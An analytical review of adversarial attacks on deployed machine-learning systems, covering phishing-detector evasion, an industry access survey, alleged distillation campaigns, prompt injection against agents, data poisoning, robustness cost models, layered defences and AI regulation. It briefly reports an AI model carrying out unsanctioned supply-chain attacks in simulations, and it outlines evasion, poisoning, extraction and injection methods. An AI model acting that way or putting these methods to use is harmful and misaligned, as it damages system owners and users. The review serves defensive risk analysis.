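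Later researchers have sometimes treated the missing evidence as a finding. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade an intrusion detector. It argues that defending against such attacks has little benefit. Its stronger reasons are that outsiders can't see the gradients of a deployed detector and that the detector isn't built to answer their queries.

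Evidence from a much larger collection of phishing sites is more mixed. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2025) tested detectors on 451,000 real phishing websites, and some that had been highly accurate on curated data performed notably badly. The study found simple evasions, such as removing the logo, but also pages that imitated harmless logos or attacked the detection software directly.

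### Fooling the victim as well

A phishing page has to deceive a person after it gets past the detector, and most published threat models omit that person. If an ordinary phishing page has a 2 percent chance of passing the detector and then deceives half of its visitors, it deceives 1 percent of the people the phisher lures. An altered page that passes 60 percent of the time but deceives only 30 percent of its visitors would deceive 18 percent of them, so the phisher gains from the alteration even though it makes the page less convincing.

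Draganovic and colleagues showed evasive phishing pages to 126 people without telling them the study was about phishing. Some well-made pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, but most participants easily recognised others as suspicious. Yuan and colleagues ran a larger study with 470 people. Half judged a mix of legitimate and ordinary phishing pages, and the other half judged a mix of legitimate and altered phishing pages. Three of the four kinds of alteration made in the laboratory left the pages about as convincing as ordinary phishing pages, but the fourth, adding typing errors, made people more suspicious.

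Participants often overlooked a completely new background, even though it is a very large change by any of the usual norms. This supports Gilmer and colleagues' objection that real attackers have little reason to keep their changes small.

People spotted the evasive pages collected from real phishers more easily than ordinary phishing pages. Evasion may therefore lose phishers some victims, but the two sets of pages also imitated different mixes of brands, which could explain part of the difference. Yuan and colleagues also told participants to look for phishing and showed them only screenshots without web addresses. Distracted people on real websites would probably be worse at spotting phishing in general.

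### Queries are a poor measure of effort

Researchers usually measure the effort behind a black-box attack by counting queries, which leaves out the time people spend devising it. In a 2021 contest, participants had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but Apruzzese and colleagues found that the winners were the last to submit their solution and the third-placed team was the first. Both teams relied only on their own expertise.

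A criminal might well prefer the third-placed team's approach. If the detector's owner sets no query limit, the 288 extra queries hardly matter, and a phishing page that is ready a week earlier can start earning money sooner. Under a strict limit, the winners' slower approach, which used fewer queries, would be more valuable. The submission times are only a rough guide to effort, since a team can start late or wait before submitting.

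Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 1,549 papers from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They classed 88 as adversarial machine learning, and 78 of those considered only deep learning. Just three estimated the monetary cost of an attack or defence, and they counted only expenses, not people's time. Readers of these papers therefore usually can't tell whether the attacks are too expensive for criminals. The review doesn't settle that question either, because it covers only what researchers measure.

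### What companies let outsiders do

An attack also needs access, and for a long time nobody knew how much access companies gave. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024). They asked what outsiders could see or change, and compared the answers with what six kinds of attack require: poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model extraction, membership inference and attribute inference (learning sensitive properties of the training data).

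Every kind of attack was possible against at least some of the systems. In the most common arrangement, reported by 32.8 percent of respondents, outsiders could submit inputs and see the outputs but had no access to the model or its training data. Another 25.1 percent gave outsiders none of this access, and the same share left at least one of the questions unanswered.

White-box evasion was possible in only 4.1 percent of cases, and black-box evasion in 34.6 percent. Outsiders had the access needed for extraction in 35.3 percent of cases, for membership inference in 37.3 percent, and for attribute inference, which requires the model's parameters, in 4.8 percent. In some of these cases the attack would have been pointless because the model or the training data was already public.

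Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker. Their comparison of query limits illustrates this:

| Number of queries | Black-box evasion papers needing this many | Extraction papers needing this many | Respondents allowing this many (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 36.5 |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4 |
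| More than 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | – | – | 15.6 |

The remaining 19.1 percent didn't answer. Research concentrates on the middle rows, while companies tend to allow either very few queries or unlimited queries.

The mismatch matters less than it seems from the table, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on every system with a higher limit or none. The last three rows, which cover the systems open to such an attack, add up to 24.1 percent of respondents. Cutting the requirement to 100 queries would add only 4.8 points. An attack that needed a handful of queries could reach up to 15.5 points more, so Grosse and colleagues have good reason to ask for research on attacks with fewer than 100 queries.

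Assumptions about attackers' access to training data seem even more generous. An earlier review of 16 poisoning papers found that 13 assumed the attacker could alter 10 to 30 percent of the data, and the other three assumed even more. Only 6.6 percent of survey respondents said outsiders could access their training data, while 71.6 percent said outsiders couldn't.

Attackers may still be able to poison the data at its source. Among respondents whose training data was closed to outsiders, 47.1 percent used nothing from public sources, but at least 42 percent used some. One attacker may control only a small part of that public data. If a company takes 20 percent of its data from the web, that share may come from a thousand unrelated websites, of which the attacker controls one. But a percentage can also make an attack look harder than it is, since Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents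 to plant a simple backdoor in language models of every size they tested. Of the respondents, 48.1 percent also fine-tuned models that came from somebody else, and an attacker who tampers with such a model doesn't need the company's data.

### How far the survey can be trusted

Grosse and colleagues recruited participants between April and July 2023 through social media, online communities and personal contacts. Only 201 of the 271 participants answered every question. Europeans and North Americans were overrepresented, and participants had to be able to read English. The paper gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which is right for a random sample of this size. This sample was not random, so the real uncertainty is larger.

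The survey may also understate how much access attackers have. It grouped clients with employees as insiders, so some systems that appear closed to outsiders may be open to anyone who becomes a customer. Grosse and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents could report only the means of access they knew about. Respondents' knowledge of AI security had no statistically significant relationship with the access they reported.

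Grosse and colleagues also excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. Their figures therefore describe companies that build or train models. They are little help in estimating how exposed a company is to prompt injection when it connects a ready-made assistant to its email.

### Crimes and demonstrations

People do attack deployed models. Several US states used the company ID.me's face-recognition service to check the identity of people claiming unemployment benefits. According to NIST, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, held up pictures or videos of someone else, or used deepfakes (images or videos faked with AI). The man in the wigs, whose case prosecutors described later, was part of the same wave of fraud.

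These people wanted money and tried whatever might work. Their methods fit the general definition of evasion, but hardly any fit the threat model with a perturbation budget. The total of 80,000 includes only attempts that the company noticed, so it doesn't show how many others succeeded unnoticed. A person who tried five times may also be counted five times.

Other well-known cases come from researchers. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entries include cases where researchers evaded a malware detector made by the security company Cylance and the email protection sold by another, Proofpoint. In the Proofpoint case, researchers trained a stand-in model and used what they learned from it against the real product. NIST describes these and similar ATLAS entries as demonstrations that did not lead to attacks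 in the wild.

A demonstration on a commercial product is much better evidence of a weakness than a test on a model that researchers built themselves, but it can't show that a criminal would find the same attack worthwhile. Counting ATLAS entries as incidents would therefore exaggerate the amount of crime, though the entries are still evidence that researchers have beaten products people rely on.

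### Prompt injection in 2026

The same distinction applies to attacks on agents. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams demonstrated four different ways to break AI agents within ten days in July 2026. One attack targeted Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and another poisoned an agent's memory. A month later, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals were developing tools for injecting instructions into agents. Building such tools is evidence of intent, but it doesn't establish that anyone has lost money to them.

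The clearest recorded use of prompt injection outside a laboratory came from a large company, Alibaba Cloud. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the company had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for data on the user's computer and for the agents' own operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud said the prompts were part of its anti-abuse measures and that it would stop sending them.

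A threat model limited to criminal attackers would not cover this case. Alibaba Cloud might have seen the agents as the attackers. For someone whose agent received such a prompt, an outside party was trying to make the agent reveal private data, which is indirect prompt injection whatever the sender's motive.

### The dispute over distillation

Published assumptions and alleged practice may differ most for model extraction. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting capabilities from American language models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The agencies accept that it can be legitimate, but allege that these companies broke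 the American developers' terms of use and got around geographic restrictions.

According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, the companies have collected billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests since at least late 2024. They allegedly spread the requests across many providers and intermediaries so that no single one would notice the pattern. The agencies also say the Chinese government was probably aware.

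China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation the next day. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, reports the ministry's position that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and that calling it an attack is a double standard. The ministry also accused Washington of trying to suppress competition and threatened countermeasures. It said the claims lacked factual and legal grounds, according to China Economic Review's *China warns of retaliation against US AI distillation allegations* (2026).

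The two governments disagree about what happened and what to call it. Even if every factual claim in the advisory is correct, its argument for calling the activity malicious depends largely on how the companies obtained the outputs, because a customer who trains a model on outputs with the owner's permission uses the same technique without attacking anyone.

If the allegations are even roughly accurate, a rival developer with many accounts could make millions of queries. Limits for each account do little against such an attacker, just as a limit of 50 queries a day did little against the phisher with 200 accounts. Ten of the 40 extraction papers assumed more than 100,000 queries, which seems excessive given the limits that most companies reported in the survey of practitioners. Researchers may therefore have assumed too many queries for an ordinary outsider but too few for a well-funded competitor.

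### Do few recorded cases mean low risk?

It is tempting to conclude from the short list of known crimes that the risk is small. But an attack enters the record only if someone notices it and then reports it:

$$\text{recorded cases} = \text{attacks} \times P(\text{noticed}) \times P(\text{reported} \mid \text{noticed})$$

Nobody seems to know what share of attacks victims notice or report. If, for illustration, victims noticed 5 percent of attacks and reported a tenth of those, 1,000 attacks would produce about five records. Even 600 attacks would have a 5 percent chance of leaving no record at all, since $0.995^{600} \approx 0.05$. When Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to rate the detectability of attacks on a scale from 1 to 100, the answers were spread around 50 and contained too little information to analyse.

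The phishing study gives an example of missing records. The search of the AI Incident Database found no adversarial examples, but the study found 100 pages that looked like deliberate evasion in one company's queue for a single month. Security companies rarely publish such data, and Draganovic and colleagues had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to get theirs. Grosse and colleagues also cite an earlier survey in which practitioners reported cases of evasion and poisoning.

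A lack of reports is better evidence that an attack is rare when the attack is easy to notice. If someone altered a stop sign and caused a crash, there would be damage and probably an investigation, so a lack of reports is some evidence that this rarely happens. For attacks that are harder to notice, it is almost no evidence. Someone who extracts a model may look like an ordinary paying customer, a backdoor can stay hidden until its trigger appears, and the victims of membership inference may never learn that anyone checked whether their data was used in training.

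Attackers may also use simple methods because they still work. A phisher who can get through with a cropped logo has no reason to learn gradient-based attacks, however effective they might be. Spammers likewise changed their disguises only as filters improved. An owner who blocks today's simple tricks could therefore face more elaborate ones later. It still makes sense to block the simple tricks first, because they are letting phishing pages through now, and some phishers will give up or move to an easier target when those tricks stop working.

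Records of past attacks also reflect how much skilled work attacks used to take. Once a criminal has built a tool for prompt injection, buyers can use it without the skill needed to make it. AI agents may further reduce the need for human skill. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and then reached personal data. Spain's data protection agency is investigating. As reported, the agent was the attacker's tool and nobody had to fool a model, so the case isn't an adversarial attack. But it involves the kind of skilled work that decided the 2021 contest, and none of the 88 papers estimated what that work costs.

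## How are deployed systems protected, and when is a robust model worth its cost?

The owner of a phishing detector who worries about evasion can train a more robust model, or keep the existing model and change who may query it, how new training data is checked or what happens after a doubtful verdict. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should make such changes before training a more robust model. They support this with a small cost model, a list of alternatives and eight case studies.

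### The break-even point

In the cost model, an ordinary model is right about a share $A$ of normal inputs and a robust one about a share $A - z$, so $z$ is the accuracy lost to robust training. A share $p$ of all inputs is hostile. A mistake on a normal input costs $c_n$, and a mistake on a hostile one costs $c_a$. Raff and colleagues assume that every hostile input fools the ordinary model, while the robust model misjudges hostile inputs only as often as normal ones. The two models are equally expensive when

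$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p = c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a\,p\,(1-A+z)$$

The left side is the average cost of the ordinary model's mistakes, and the right side is the same for the robust model. Solving for $z$ gives the most accuracy that a robust model can lose and still be worth having:

$$z = \frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p}$$

The simplified equation printed in the paper leaves out a factor of $z$ and doesn't lead to this result, but the paper's main example agrees with it. If the two kinds of mistake cost the same, the formula reduces to $z = pA$. With 95 percent accuracy and 1 percent of inputs hostile, $z$ is 0.95 points, so a robust model has to be at least 94.05 percent accurate. If a hostile mistake costs ten times as much as a normal one,

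$$z = \frac{10 \times 0.01 \times 0.95}{0.99 + 0.10} \approx 0.087$$

and the robust model can lose about 8.7 points. The table gives the largest acceptable loss, in percentage points, for other values.

| Share of inputs that are hostile | Equal costs | Hostile mistake costs 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| 1 percent | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 |
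| 5 percent | 4.75 | 32.8 | 79.8 |

A robust model can be worth its cost even when attacks are rare, if each attack causes a large enough loss. Raff and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses a model to approve loans. If the model wrongly approves an honest borrower, the borrower may still repay, or a court may recover the money. A fraudster can move the money to a country that won't help recover it, and the loss may be orders of magnitude larger.

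Real robust models prevent only some of the mistakes that attacks cause, and these must outweigh the extra mistakes they make on clean inputs. The leading robust model for CIFAR-10 images is 1.1 points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary model on the same leaderboard, but it gets 73.71 percent of attacked images right, while the ordinary model gets none right. If mistakes on clean and attacked images are equally harmful, the robust model is the better choice when $0.7371\,p > 0.011\,(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of images that are attacked, so $p$ must exceed about 1.5 percent. The best ordinary classifier is 5.8 points more accurate than the robust model, which raises the threshold to about 7 percent, assuming attacks always fool that classifier too.

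Training costs raise the threshold further. Raff and colleagues put the computation for robust training at 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual amount. If $D$ is the extra training cost per input and every mistake costs $c$, the break-even point is

$$c = \frac{D}{pA - z}$$

Suppose an ordinary model costs 5,000 dollars to train, a robust one costs 500,000, and the robust one is half a percentage point less accurate. If 1 percent of inputs are hostile, the robust model prevents a net $0.0095 - 0.005 = 0.0045$ mistakes per input. If each mistake costs one dollar, the robust model has to classify 110 million inputs to recover the extra 495,000 dollars, and again after each full retraining. A large email provider might process that many inputs in a day, but a small company might never reach that number.

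### Does the attack rate stay the same?

The model holds $p$ fixed, but attackers decide how often to attack partly by how well it works. Suppose an owner sees that 1 percent of pages are hostile, decides that robustness isn't worthwhile and switches to an ordinary model. Phishers notice that their altered pages now get through and send more of them, until 5 percent of pages are hostile. At that rate, the robust model would have been worth keeping even if it was 4.75 points less accurate. The owner needs to know the rate that an ordinary model would attract, but can't measure it while the robust model is discouraging attacks.

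Raff and colleagues concede that the risk changes over time. They expect that if a company improves only its conventional security, attacks on its models will eventually become the easiest way in. They advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans, and they want governments, banks and suppliers of widely used models to work on it now.

Raff and colleagues' estimates of the attack rate are also judgments. They consider nine combinations of attack and attacker knowledge, and rate only black-box and grey-box evasion as realistic reasons to build a robust model. They put the rate of poisoning near zero, partly because an attacker who has to modify a lot of data could use the effort better elsewhere. That argument is weaker for models trained on web text, because Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents. Raff and colleagues also doubt that anyone would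 steal a model, because building one is easier and a copy is always behind the original. However, US agencies allege that several companies have copied models through distillation.

Cheaper skilled labour could also raise the attack rate. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost 168 dollars, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost 429 dollars.

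The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and switched off a Windows feature that protects passwords. The computers ran automated protection, but no security team monitored them. A configuration error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small, had no real users and ran entirely on-premises, which is unusual for a company today.

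The test did not involve fooling a classifier, so it is evidence only about the cost of skilled computer work. But that cost affects whether an attack is profitable. In the earlier example, a phisher needed 32 pages to recover the 5,000 dollars spent on copying the detector. Nobody has shown that a detector can be copied for 168 dollars, but if AI labour reduced the cost that far, two pages would be enough to recover it, and weekly retraining would no longer deter a phisher with ten pages a week.

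Criminals also need access to such a model without its safeguards. One way to get it is to retrain a model whose parameters are published. AISI found that these models trailed the best ones on cyber tasks by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025, but cautioned that they might not match the most recent jumps in ability. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI regards much of this cyber ability as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. Attacks may therefore keep getting cheaper even if no developer sets out to build a hacking tool. Owners can use the same models to test their own systems.

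### Protections around the model

Access control works best when attackers have to sign up to use the model. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a credit card or a cryptographic key before anyone can query a model, so that an attack isn't worth the trouble of getting access. This does little for a phishing detector in a browser, because the detector checks the page when a victim visits it and the phisher never has to sign up.

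Another kind of access control may replace the model in identity checks. Fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face recognition, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Raff and colleagues suggest that people should instead have registered in person and received a cryptographic key for signing invoices. This would have been a better solution than a more robust face recogniser, because a key doesn't depend on anyone's appearance.

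Data provenance means keeping a record of where training data came from and who changed it. Raff and colleagues propose digitally signing each example together with its label. If someone later changes either, the signature no longer matches and the owner can go back to a clean version. The signature can't reveal that an example was already poisoned when it arrived, or that the person who labelled it was working for the attacker. Having several people label each example makes it harder for a dishonest labeller to succeed. Signatures give less protection to a company that collects millions of web pages, because they prove only that a page hasn't changed since the company collected it.

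Rate limits slow down attackers who learn from a model's answers, though the phisher with 200 accounts could get around a per-account limit. Retraining the model limits how long those answers stay useful. Raff and colleagues suggest retraining every quarter, and cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for white-box attackers. An attack that takes two days to prepare could still be used for most of the quarter, so the right interval depends on how quickly attackers work.

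Human review can stop bad data and bad updates before they affect users. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users while it was running, and in 2016 they taught it to write racist tweets. Raff and colleagues think that having a person check the incoming data and approve each update would have greatly reduced the risk and cost little compared with the scandal.

Reviewing every output is usually too expensive, so owners tend to send only the uncertain cases to people, as the phishing company did with its queue. Random audits also cover the verdicts that the model gives with high confidence. If reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen verdicts and find no attacks, the owner can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.3 percent of inputs are attacks, since $0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$. This gives an estimate of $p$ for the cost model, provided that the reviewers can recognise attacks.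 Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 checks.

### Facebook's layers

Large services combine these protections. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defence as a series of layers that each mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks that depend on volume, such as sending thousands of variants to see which get through. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The final decision draws on several layers and is delayed, so spammers have trouble telling which of their changes affected it.

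A spammer has to get past every layer. If three layers each miss 20 percent of spam and their mistakes are unrelated, only $0.2^3$, or 0.8 percent, gets through. But if the same trick can fool all three, they may together miss almost 20 percent. Layers help most when they measure different things, such as the age of an account, its sending pattern and the text of a message. False alarms also accumulate, so three layers that each block 1 percent of legitimate messages could together block nearly 3 percent.

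A published attack can succeed and still pose little risk to the deployed system. Researchers evaded Proofpoint's email protection by attacking one part of it, but Raff and colleagues judge the remaining risk low because the other parts still worked. By contrast, home users could install Cylance's malware detector, so attackers could take it apart and find strings of text that made malware look harmless. Raff and colleagues see robust training as one of the few workable remedies in that case, and it reportedly became part of the fix.

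Raff and colleagues conclude from the eight cases that robust models help most when attackers can take the product apart or when an earlier break-in has exposed the model or its data. They took most of the cases from the ATLAS catalogue, left out attacks that relied only on human effort, and reasoned about what would have helped without testing the remedies. The pattern is plausible, but it is weak evidence about how well any particular remedy works.

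### Finding failures before and after release

Red teaming means looking for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. It reliably finds some. Participants in the injection competition succeeded against every model, although the developers had presumably already tested their models. Red teams also find failures that occur without an attacker. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

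A red team's result applies to the system it attacked, so a company can't assume that its email agent is safe just because the same model did well in somebody else's product. *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (Geller, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA got very different outcomes from two simulated attacks on organisations, neither of them specific to AI.

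Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend them as a way for companies and researchers to work together, since researchers rarely get to test a complete commercial system. In the Cylance and Proofpoint cases, outside researchers reported a weakness in a finished product, and the company responded. These were ordinary disclosures, so they don't show that paying for reports produces more of them. A bounty is also less likely to attract someone who can earn more by exploiting the weakness.

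In a staged release, a developer gives a system to a few users before offering it to everyone. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 uses, a trial with 5,000 uses has a 99 percent chance of revealing it. But attackers may not be in the trial, or may wait until more victims are using the system. A staged release is therefore better at finding accidents than attacks, unless the early users include a red team. OpenAI increased its testing of safeguards and security controls before releasing Astra, because early tests couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability.

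Monitoring can reveal attacks that continue after release, especially those that need many attempts, such as the fraud that ID.me noticed. Raff and colleagues suggest comparing customers' behavior with what the model's owner knows about them. For example, a translation service's customer who seems to live in France but queries many language pairs, none involving French, may be copying the model. The customer might instead be a linguist, so the owner should investigate before closing the account. Attackers can avoid this kind of detection by spreading their queries across many accounts, as the distillation campaigns allegedly did.

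Owners can also look for their stolen data in other systems. In 2011 Google presented evidence that Microsoft's Bing was copying its search results, which Microsoft denied. Raff and colleagues apply the idea to training data. They suggest keeping the original offline and using a marked copy for everyday work. The owner may then be able to recognise the marked copy in a thief's model, though this doesn't prevent the theft.

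Someone also has to respond to what monitoring finds. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, who described gaps in both preparedness and response. NIST lists several topics for further work, including collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents and deciding which tasks belong to the model's developer, the company deploying it and the user. For example, if instructions hidden in an email make an assistant leak a document, the company that deployed the assistant may have the logs while only the developer can change the model.

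### Does NIST's proof rule out permanent guardrails?

NIST bases its case for continuous monitoring and updating on its June 2026 proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Apostol Vassilev, who also leads the work on NIST's taxonomy, wrote the proof.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, starts with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy divides all prompts into acceptable and forbidden ones. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make one longer by adding a harmless sentence. A checker is a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the proof is valid. The argument then concerns one kind of statement about a forbidden prompt $x$:

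$$T:\ \text{every program that outputs } x \text{ is longer than } n \text{ bits}$$

Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. Now take a program that searches through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. When the checker accepts a proof of $T$ for some prompt, the program outputs that prompt and stops.

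The search program contains the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, and a fixed amount of other code, so for large enough $n$ it is much shorter than $n$ bits. If it ever output a prompt, it would be a short program for a prompt that provably has none. This is impossible, so the checker never accepts a proof of $T$ for any forbidden prompt, although $T$ is true of infinitely many. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin published this form of Gödel's argument in 1974, and Vassilev applies it to forbidden prompts.

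The theorem does not imply that some prompt will evade every policy, because it concerns the length of programs, whereas a guardrail only has to recognise forbidden prompts. A policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb" covers infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies, yet a few lines of code can recognise them all. The proof even assumes a program that can tell forbidden prompts from acceptable ones, since its search program has to pick out the forbidden ones.

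Vassilev also covers real systems, which limit prompt length, but uses the same statement about program length, so the result has the same gap. With a length limit, there are finitely many prompts, and a list could in principle contain every forbidden one. That list would be far too long to build, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{80}$ prompts of just 20 words.

Vassilev's informal argument about ambiguity is more convincing than the theorem. A request to explain how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and the words alone may not reveal which. Unlike a ban on one word, policies about harm depend on who is asking.

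NIST's policy combines red teams that search constantly for new adversarial prompts, regular updates that block what they find, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This policy makes sense even without the theorem, because adaptive attacks break published defences so often that owners should plan for failure.

Even if the theorem proved everything that NIST attributes to it, it would show only that a successful prompt exists, not how hard it is to find. Vassilev wants to make finding one cost more than attackers can afford. Whether updates achieve this depends on the costs to attackers and defenders, and falling labour costs could help either side. Vassilev claims only that adding known adversarial prompts to the policy may be effective. Limiting the damage from a successful prompt depends less on whether attackers can afford to find one. For example,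 an email agent that has no permission to forward messages can't forward them, whatever prompt an attacker finds.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the most direct legal duty to defend against adversarial attacks. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The systems must also resist outsiders who try to change their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

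Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", but sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy. It allows backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, which seems to leave room for the protections outside the model that Raff and colleagues recommend. It also separates resilience against errors and faults from resilience against attackers, so a system could satisfy one requirement and fail the other. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) draws a similar distinction in the technical literature, where non-adversarial robustness often concerns distribution shift.

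These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU postponed both dates in May 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply, but by October only one had appeared, on quality management. Companies therefore still have to work out for themselves what an appropriate defence is.

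US states have focused on the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue 72 hours to report such incidents, with fines of up to 1 million dollars for a first violation. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced further steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Ziosi and colleagues expect California's choices to influence AI governance elsewhere in the US and abroad (*Trust but Verify*, 2026).

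SB 53's reporting duties will add little to the record of adversarial attacks. As passed in 2025, the law counts the theft of a model's parameters as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Other incidents must involve catastrophic harm, a loss of control that hurts someone, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A developer would normally have nothing to report if a competitor copied its model through millions of queries, and neither would a company whose phishing detector missed a thousand altered pages.
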